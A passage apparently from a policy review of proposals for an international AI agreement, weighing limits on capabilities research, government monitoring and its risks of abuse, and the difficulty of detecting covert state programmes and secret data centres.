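Limits on research are open to objection in principle because they would punish people for developing and sharing ideas. Scher cites precedents for restricting research, including ethics review of studies on human subjects and the US Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapon designs by default. The nuclear example is the closest, but weapon designs have few civilian uses, while efficient training methods make ordinary products cheaper. Barnett would restrict only research that increases general AI capabilities. That would spare most computer science, but Scher admits that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, so even a narrow rule would sometimes stop harmless work. Scher also thinks that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Such monitoring becomes more useful as AI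 systems do more of the research.

A government could also abuse its new powers. Scher warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of sensitive information. But he argues that some mechanisms, such as whistleblower channels, intrude very little, and that automated reviews could involve a human only when they flag a problem. Baker and colleagues would confine monitoring to very large projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards are plausible where courts and a free press can uphold them. In a state without either, the government could use the agreement as a pretext for surveillance it already wanted. Confining monitoring to large projects also conflicts with a cap that has to fall every year.

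The practical objection to research limits is that inspectors would miss too much, because about half of the published innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100 chips. Supporters can answer that a programme still has to find out which ideas work at large scale, that few people have the skills to advance the frontier, and that most organisations would obey a law that carried prison sentences.

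A determined state is harder to deter. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But according to Scher, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice. He considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, especially if AI systems become good at research before an agreement takes effect. A covert programme needs both chips and scarce experts, so investigators can look for either, but once AI systems can do the research it will need only the chips.
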